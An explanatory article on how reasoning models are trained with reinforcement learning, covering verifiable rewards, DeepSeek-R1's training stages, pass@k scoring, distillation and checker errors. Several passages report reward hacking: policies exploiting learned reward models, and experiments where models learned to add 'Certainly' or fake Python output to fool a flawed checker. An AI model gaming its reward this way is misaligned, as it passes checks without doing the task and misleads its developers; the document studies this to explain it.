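# Reinforcement learning for reasoning models: the training recipes and how labs report them

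## What reinforcement learning does in a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, and has learned to do so largely through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Its developers give it problems with checkable answers, let it attempt each one many times, and adjust it so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. OpenAI made this method famous with its o1 model in September 2024, and most other developers soon adopted it. Their published accounts of it range from a short announcement to the full data and code.

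### From next-token prediction to chain of thought

A language model reads and writes text in short chunks called tokens. A common word may be one token, while a rare word may be split into several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and reinforcement learning depends on this variation.

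In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The base model for R1, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it often makes a poor assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

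Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows that gap. People or other models write good responses to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them token by token. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. The weakness is that the model copies whatever the examples contain, and *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human solutions to hard problems tend to leave out the useful parts, such as rechecking a step.

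The working is called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a sufficiently large model would produce one if the prompt contained a few worked examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47% without further training. It helps partly because the model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so a longer response applies more computation to a harder problem, and each step the model writes becomes input for the next. A reasoning model doesn't need worked examples in the prompt, because training has made a long chain its normal way of responding.

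### One problem through the loop

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. The training set needs only the question and that number, with no worked solution.

In this invented example, the policy (the model being trained) produces four rollouts, or complete responses. The mistakes in them are common.

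| Rollout | Numbers it adds up | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 | 77 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 | 78 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 | 75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 3, 5, 9, 11, 13, 17, 19 | 77 | 1 | +0.5 |

A verifier, here a few lines of code, pulls the final number out of each response and compares it with 77. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. The advantage is the reward minus a baseline, here the average of the four rewards, 0.5. The training program then changes the parameters so that every token in A and D becomes slightly more probable in its place, and every token in B and C slightly less. It then moves to the next batch of problems and eventually returns to this one.

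*ReSyn* (2026) has the same loop in general form. For a question $Q$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ generates solutions $a_1, \ldots, a_G$, the verifier $V$ gives each a reward $r_i = V(a_i)$, and the update makes rewarded solutions more likely. In the simplest version, with $A_i$ for the advantage, the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid Q).$$

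Algorithms such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) add scaling and safety limits to this step.

Rollout D treats 9 as prime and leaves out 2 and 7, but its total is still correct because 2 + 7 = 9. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so D receives the same reward as A. Training on a variety of problems corrects this. If asked how many primes lie below 20, a model that made the same errors would answer seven instead of eight and receive no reward. If all four rollouts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

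Real training runs repeat this many times. R1-Zero, the simpler of the two models in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That is more than five million rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long, or up to 65,536 late in the run.

The loop can only reinforce something the model already does occasionally. Lambert describes it as making robust the behaviours that worked only sometimes in the base model, and reports that several sources found this training viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and written-out reasoning in pretraining, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's reasoning, which some people describe as self-taught, therefore comes partly from that text. Lambert also notes that the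 gains carry over to new questions and to some domains outside the training set, so the model is not just memorising the training problems.

### A model of preferences or a checker

Labs used reinforcement learning to train language models before reasoning models existed, but they scored responses differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's outputs. They trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. A learned score is hard to avoid for requests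 with no single right answer, such as "explain opportunity cost".

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to say "ground truth" instead of "verifiable", but that wording fits mathematics better than code, because many different programs compute the Fibonacci numbers correctly. A checker can test any of them by running it on a few inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct values, such as 55 for the tenth number.

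A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore used rule-based rewards instead of learned reward models to train R1-Zero on reasoning problems.

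Automatic checking works for only some tasks. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training problems because it could not easily tell whether they were correct, and no simple program can grade an essay. Developers therefore use both automatic checking and RLHF to train the same model, and Lambert stresses that reasoning models still go through a lot of RLHF.

Using a checker did not produce a large improvement by itself either. In the 8-billion-parameter version of *Tülu 3*, the RLVR stage raised the score on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6% and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, from 42.0% to 43.7%. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to scores already being close to the test's maximum.

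### Counting successes and cost

A score means little without the number of attempts allowed, because a model's responses vary from one attempt to the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. The two can differ widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

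Their way of calculating pass@k has become standard. Generate $n$ samples per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n are all wrong. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 samples pass, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is 0.948. The simpler formula $1-(1-0.25)^{10}$ gives 0.944. Chen and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is biased, though the difference is small here. The samples must also be independent attempts, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises work that instead puts the number of test cases a single program passed into the formula.

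Pass@k can overstate a model's usefulness because it gives credit for a correct answer even if nobody can pick it out from the other samples. A majority vote avoids this problem by scoring only the most common answer. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 scored 74% with one sample per question and 83% with a majority vote over 64 samples, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). An AIME paper has only 15 questions, so one lucky guess adds almost seven percentage points to the score. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore reports pass@1 averaged over 64 attempts at each AIME question.

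Labs usually report training compute in GPU-hours, each equal to one graphics processor running for one hour. R1-Zero took 512 processors about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Adding R1 and the preparation of its SFT data brings the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* prices at 294,000 dollars, assuming a rent of two dollars per GPU-hour. That total excludes the pretraining of the base model. The largest reinforcement learning run in *Tülu 3* used 256 processors for 46 hours, a little under 12,000 GPU-hours. These comparisons are rough, since a newer processor does more in an hour than an older one.

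### o1 and R1

Researchers were rewarding language models for correct answers well before o1. Lambert traces the idea through work that began in 2022 with STaR, the self-taught reasoner. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI showed that o1's accuracy on AIME problems rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each question. Developers could therefore improve accuracy by using more compute during training or when the model answers. Both of OpenAI's charts put compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains required multiplying the compute. On AIME, o1 scored 74%, while GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, had averaged 12%. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, and it showed users a summary in place of the raw chain of thought.

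In January 2025, DeepSeek published the method it used to train R1-Zero. It started from a pretrained model, skipped SFT, and rewarded the model only for correct answers and for keeping to a simple format. The model's AIME pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its responses grew steadily longer without any instruction to write at length, and that words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. R1 added rounds of SFT and further reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Other labs followed within months. In July 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) called reasoning models a standard part of new releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released a week earlier, came in three sizes, each with five or six levels of reasoning effort. Almost all the leading models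 of late 2026 reason in this way.

### What a release allows outsiders to do

Outsiders can send questions to a closed model such as o1 through the developer's service and read the answers. An open-weight model, such as R1, has parameters that anyone can download, run and train further, though the developer may withhold the training data and code. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

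Open weights are much more common than open data. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. According to the list, developers released weights for 24 of them and all or most of the data for ten. One of the ten is Olmo 3 Think, whose developers documented every stage of its development from pretraining on. *Tülu 3* is less completely open. Its data, code and checkpoints cover everything its team did, but the team started from Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data Meta has not released.

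Any such report can be judged on three separate questions: whether a reader can understand the method, whether an outsider can rerun it, and whether rerunning it gives the same result. *DeepSeek-R1* explains its method well, giving the reward rules, learning rate and number of rollouts. Nobody outside DeepSeek can rerun it exactly, because the training problems are not public. Even a complete release does not guarantee the same result. To save time, Lambert and colleagues generated rollouts while updating the model. They warn that this can feed the model stale rollouts and make a run hard to reproduce, so they always trained on the second-latest batch. Results also depend on grading. When they let their program look for the final answer in three places in a response instead of one, some MATH scores rose by up to ten points.

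## Ordering the training stages and choosing the problems

A lab can start reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, or first use SFT to train the model on examples of worked reasoning. Skipping SFT saves preparation and lets the model develop its own way of working. Starting with SFT gives the model a readable style and a higher initial success rate, so more of the early rollouts earn a reward. DeepSeek tried both on the same pretrained model and published scores for intermediate checkpoints, so its two R1 models show the effects of each choice fairly directly.

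### Starting without examples

DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero because it suspected that human examples would narrow the range of solutions the model tried. The prompt template specified only that reasoning go inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another. After training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% pass@1 on AIME 2024 and 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 samples. The biggest gains came on hard problems. In *DeepSeek-R1*'s breakdown of MATH scores by difficulty, levels 1 to 3 reach 90 to 95% early in the run and stay there, while level 5 climbs from about 55% to 90%.

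R1-Zero's responses grew longer partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, when both accuracy and response length jumped. DeepSeek emphasizes an "aha moment", a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" as it went back over its work. The word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek raised the length limit at about the same time, which may explain some of the spike.

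R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning mixed two languages and its reinforcement learning used only reasoning problems. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges pairs of responses to general requests.

Direct reinforcement learning also needs a capable starting model. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and the responses became repetitive as they grew longer. The method began to work at 32 billion parameters. Factors other than size also matter, because DeepSeek later got Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

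DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so its training data could not have included o1's outputs. That control is harder to arrange now. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI filtered other models' reasoning traces for SFT and used the same filters for midtraining, a late phase of pretraining. The institute also trains RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 directly from the base model, but that model had probably already been trained on many long chains of thought.

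### R1's four stages

DeepSeek first trained R1 to imitate thousands of worked examples, called "cold-start" data, before any reinforcement learning. The team sampled several R1-Zero responses to each prompt and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it to match, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* says the motive was mainly the user's experience. People prefer reasoning in the first person, so R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we". It also warns that DeepSeek engineered this lively style, which may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

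The first reinforcement learning stage used reasoning problems, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language. Next came rejection sampling, in which the team drew many responses from the improved model and kept only the correct ones. That gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions, translation and software, and used the whole set for a second round of SFT. The second reinforcement learning stage mixed reasoning problems with general requests. These are the scores in the peer-reviewed version of the work, by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*:

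| Checkpoint | Stage just completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IF-Eval | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 | 46.6 | 1,444 |
| Dev1 | Cold-start SFT | 59.0 | 50.1 | 71.7 | 1,534 |
| Dev2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 55.8 | 72.0 | 1,687 |
| Dev3 | Rejection sampling and SFT | 78.1 | 62.1 | 78.1 | 1,746 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 87.6 | 83.3 | 2,029 |

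DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning the original pretrained model, not R1-Zero, on thousands of solutions. This raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made in 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues describe Dev1 as a partial step back from R1-Zero in reasoning and blame the small size of the cold-start set, but this description understates the cold start's benefit a little. The solutions came from R1-Zero, though, so DeepSeek had to run that reinforcement learning first.

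The first reinforcement learning stage recovered 15 points on AIME but did little to improve responses to general requests. On Arena-Hard, another test judged by GPT-4, the score fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

For Dev3, DeepSeek started again from the pretrained model. It kept none of Dev2's parameters and passed on Dev2's skill only as text for the new model to imitate. Dev3 still scored four points higher on AIME. That difference is small for such a short test, but evidently no skill was lost through imitation. The added software examples helped raise the score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing in several programming languages, from 25.6% to 44.8%. But Dev3 also lost some knowledge, and its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 91.9% to 86.4%.

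The last stage produced the large gain on AlpacaEval. DeepSeek included general requests, scored by reward models, only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training against those models can lead the policy to exploit them. The Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any other stage, although Guo and colleagues call the gains in code and mathematics marginal. Part of the gain on tests judged by a language model may come from training against a similar judge. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons made by another language model, using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, and R1's Arena-Hard score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3.

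The finished R1 scores only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It scores lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%), and on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The extra training stages made its reasoning readable, improved its code and made it much better at handling ordinary requests.

Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) followed nearly the same order: a long chain-of-thought cold start, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, SFT on a mix of examples with and without reasoning, then general reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats both pipelines as one loop run twice, with each stage producing material for the next. For small budgets, it recommends running the loop once, with one round of SFT and one of reinforcement learning.

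A lab also no longer needs to train its own R1-Zero to produce the first examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 Think began with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other labs' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The model's developers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, before reinforcement learning.

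### Choosing the problems

A problem is useful for this training only if a program can check the answer. The R1 pool held 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real GitHub projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, plus general requests for the last stage. The reasoning problems total 88,000, but *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and that this amounted to 1.6 passes through its data. Those figures imply about 208,000 different questions, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller total.

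Problems with checkable answers can still be checked poorly. The science questions have four to eight options, so a random guess earns the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems while preparing the cold-start data. Contest sites keep their test cases private, so the team had an older model write programs to generate tests. They threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, and of the rest kept those that caught known wrong solutions.

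Difficulty matters because the loop learns from differences between rollouts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and training uses $G$ rollouts, the chance that all of them get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

R1-Zero's training used 16 rollouts per problem. If the model solves a problem half the time, its 16 rollouts almost never have the same outcome. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, they all succeed or all fail in 44% of cases, and at 1%, in 85%. The model learns nothing from these uniform groups, so a common filter is to sample several attempts at each problem from the starting model and drop the problems that it always or never solves.

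The filter can discard problems that are hard but learnable. With eight attempts per problem, a model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all eight about two times in three, and a strict rule would then drop the problem. Pass rates also change during training. R1-Zero's results on MATH suggest that easy problems stop being informative early in a long run, which is a reason to measure pass rates again as training goes on.

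Duplicates also need to be removed, since a problem that appears five times gets five times the weight. Removing benchmark questions matters more, because a model trained on the test will look better than it is. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million pretraining documents. For the later stages, DeepSeek took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023.

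*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its text-matching filter does not catch paraphrases. The AIME 2024 problems had already been online for months when the base model's data ended in July 2024, so this filter was the main protection against training on them. The 2024 Chinese olympiad took place after that date, which makes it the cleaner test.

The mix of domains in training determines where the model improves. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt takes a long time to evaluate. R1 scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base. On AIME, where practice problems were plentiful and quick to check, R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%.

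### When a small model should copy a large one

For small models, DeepSeek recommends distillation instead. It fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without reinforcement learning. To see what the small models missed by skipping reinforcement learning, it also trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with more than 10,000 steps of it.

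| Training of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Even the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, at 55.5% on AIME, beat the larger one that had learned by trial and error.

The likely reason is that a small model produces too few successes to reinforce. If it solves a problem about once in a thousand rollouts, that one success earns only a single reward for the whole response, whereas a teacher's solution supplies every step. So distillation tends to work better when a much stronger teacher is available and the student rarely solves the problems alone. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, but that hardly matters to a lab that can download R1.

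Distillation is limited because someone must still train the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that progress at the frontier will need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Small models can also be trained with reinforcement learning after distillation. DeepSeek expected substantial gains from this but left the experiment to others.

### Separate specialists, then one model

In ordinary distillation, the student model trains only on text generated by the teacher model. When the student later generates its own text, it will make mistakes that the teacher never made, and it hasn't been trained to recover from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the response while the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. Qwen3's developers used this method to train their smaller models, with about a tenth of the GPU-hours that reinforcement learning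 needed.

By 2026 the same technique had moved to the end of the pipeline for large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate specialists for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each one starts from the same base model, goes through SFT on examples from its domain, and then gets its own reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek also trains specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. More than ten of these models then become teachers for a single student $\pi_\theta$, which minimises

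$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum covers every teacher, but the intention is that the mathematics specialist guides the student on mathematics and the coding specialist on code. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At one position in the text, with $v$ running over all possible next tokens, it is

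$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{E_i}(v)}.$$

Suppose that in the prime-number problem from the previous section, the student has to decide whether 9 is prime and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the teacher gives 0.01 and 0.99. The divergence is $0.6\log(0.6/0.01) + 0.4\log(0.4/0.99)$, or about 2.1, and it falls to zero if the student comes to match the teacher. An outcome reward would have missed this error in rollout D, where the total happened to be right, but the teacher corrects it at the token where it occurs.

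A version that needs less computation uses only the token the student picked, with $\log(\pi_{E_i}/\pi_\theta)$ as its advantage. In this example, the advantage is −4.1 for "yes" and +0.9 for "no". The average over many samples is still −2.1, but any single sample is far from it. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary at every position, even though this requires handling full sets of probabilities from more than ten very large teachers.

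The rest of the pipeline closely follows that of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which ended with reinforcement learning on all the domains mixed together. DeepSeek replaced that stage because mixed training often makes a model worse at some of its skills. An update that improves coding also changes parameters that the model uses for mathematics. Training separate specialists avoids this conflict and gives the student a fixed target in every domain. Averaging the specialists' parameters instead would often weaken some skills too. DeepSeek has since released a successor, and *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) was testing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by October.

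Other labs have made similar changes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) used one joint reinforcement learning stage, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) still trained on text and images jointly. The company switched to separate experts in July 2026. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, in *Kimi K3*, describe SFT, then nine reinforcement learning experts divided by domain and reasoning effort, then distillation from all nine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes merging just two experts, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Its developers value being able to train and evaluate each expert separately before merging them.

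*GLM-5* (2026) keeps the older sequence of reinforcement learning stages, but its developers found that training for one objective after another gradually eroded earlier skills. They added a final distillation stage to restore those skills, in which the finished checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a GLM-5 teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". The developers use the single-token version of distillation, which takes less compute and needs only one rollout per prompt because there is no group to compare.

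People outside Alibaba can't tell whether Qwen has done the same. Its top models since late 2025 have closed weights, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists the 2026 model's training data and methods as undisclosed, apart from a high-level account of its reinforcement learning. The Qwen team promised to give more detail in a later technical report, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*.

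When specialists are merged, a task that falls between two domains may have no good teacher among them. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) points out that a specialist improves mainly at its target skill and may forget others, whereas a stronger general model from outside can be better than the student at nearly everything.

The distillation run may not always be necessary. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that when specialists share a base model, the best merged parameters for each linear layer are the solution to a least-squares problem. Solving it takes a few hundred of each specialist's own answers and no further training. In its experiments, the merged model came close to matching each specialist and was more accurate on average than either. DeepSeek's objection to merging parameters may therefore apply more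 to crude averaging than to merging in general. The method requires the teacher and student to have the same size and architecture, so a small model learning from a large one still has to train.

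## Defining the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn more reward, so what the model learns depends on how the reward is assigned. Guo and colleagues credit R1's results to hard questions, enough compute and a reliable verifier. For mathematics, the verifier can be a short program, but even a short program misgrades some answers, and some kinds of error do far more damage than others.

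### Checking answers and running tests

To score a mathematical answer, a checker first extracts it from the response, often from a box that the model was told to put around it. The checker then normalises the answer, or rewrites it in a standard form, for instance without spaces or dollar signs, and compares it with the reference answer. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested one checker that makes this comparison in three stages. It tests whether the two strings are identical, then whether the answer is a number within 0.01% of the reference, and then, using an algebra program, whether the two expressions are equal, as $2(x+1)$ and $2x+2$ are.

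For code, passing a set of test cases is weaker evidence that a program is correct than matching a known answer. If the only test for a Fibonacci program is the tenth number, a program that prints 55 for every input will pass. HumanEval is a standard set of programming problems. When researchers gave it 80 times as many tests, models' pass@k scores fell by as much as 28.9%, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies.

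Developers often add terms for form. R1-Zero's reward was

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

with equal weights, and the format term checked that the reasoning sat inside the right tags. This term stops mattering once the model has learned the format. If every rollout in a group uses the tags, they all earn the same format reward, and subtracting the group's average removes it.

R1's reward also included the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target was English, a correct rollout with 90% of its words in English scored 0.1 less than one entirely in English. When every answer in a group was correct, the model had mainly this difference to learn from. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, without this term, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the term kept the language consistent and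 mathematics scores steady, but coding scores slipped slightly.

### When the checker is wrong

Xin found that Math-Verify, a widely used checking library, accepts the fraction `\frac{1}{2}` (one half, in the typesetting language LaTeX) but rejects it when a full stop follows. Suppose the question is how likely a fair die is to show an even number, and the policy produces these four rollouts:

| Rollout | Final answer | Correct? | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect checker |
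|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `\frac{1}{2}` | Yes | 1 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| B | `\frac{1}{2}.` | Yes | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| C | `\frac{1}{3}` | No | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| D | `\frac{2}{3}` | No | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

Rollout B is a false negative, a correct answer that the checker rejects. The update makes everything in B less probable, including its sound reasoning. If A had also ended with a full stop, all four rewards would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing.

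To measure how common such failures are, Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning and ran the variants through four checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the variants. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half the cases. In the default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These percentages don't predict error rates in training, because models don't produce all the variants equally often.

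In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models regrade 226,000 real responses that a common rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct. (The paper's abstract applies this figure to all responses, but it holds only for the rejected ones.) During a training run on hard problems, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, while a language model found none for only 35%. The 15-point difference consists of problems the model could have learned from but didn't.

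Xu and colleagues added a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks answers that the rule-based checker rejects. This increased the training cost by 6% and raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark they had built from answers that are hard to verify. The Qwen model's score rose by one point on MATH and fell slightly on another contest set.

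A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts. If both kinds of error strike at random, their combined effect is simple. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds the average for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.6, so the model should learn at roughly 60% of normal speed. When $J$ is zero, the reward carries no information, and when it is negative, training makes the model worse. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the flips. The formula doesn't explain every result, though, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

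Real checkers repeat the same mistakes, so a model can learn to avoid or exploit them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by adding errors to a perfect checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker rejected correct answers written in a common LaTeX format, the model stopped using the format and then caught up with normal training, so the false negatives did little more than delay learning.

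False positives that the model could learn to exploit did lasting harm. In one run, the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and kept doing mostly sound arithmetic, but once nearly every rollout earned a reward, it had little left to learn from, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. In another run, the checker accepted any response containing "python", and the model learned to write a Python program followed by an invented output. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

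The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much reward the trigger added. The error rate at the start of training predicted the damage poorly, because a rare mistake becomes common once it is rewarded. Xin found a possible naturally occurring example in the checker with the 0.01% tolerance, which rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more.

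### Scoring the steps

An outcome reward gives every token in a response the same credit, which is how rollout D in the prime-number example earned the full reward while treating 9 as prime. A process reward scores each step separately, usually with a second model called a process reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes one that estimates the probability $q$ that step $z_t$ is correct, given the problem $x$ and the steps so far, and sets the reward to

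$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_t).$$

If the scorer gave "9 is prime" a probability of 0.1, that step would receive a reward of −2.3, while a step with a probability of 0.95 would receive −0.05. The penalty is applied at the mistaken step instead of at the end of the response. A long solution with one bad step also keeps credit for its good steps, which helps most on hard problems, where few rollouts reach the right answer.

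*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites several studies in which process reward models, which score each step, improved reasoning more than models that score only the result, particularly in mathematics. DeepSeek found them good at picking the best of several finished responses but gave up on using them to train R1. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to tell whether a step is correct. It adds that machine labelling may be unreliable and that labelling by hand doesn't scale. Gupta and Joshi put the error rate in PRM800K, a well-known set of step labels, at about 20%. DeepSeek also objected that the policy inevitably learns to exploit the reward model, and that retraining the reward model takes more compute and complicates the pipeline.

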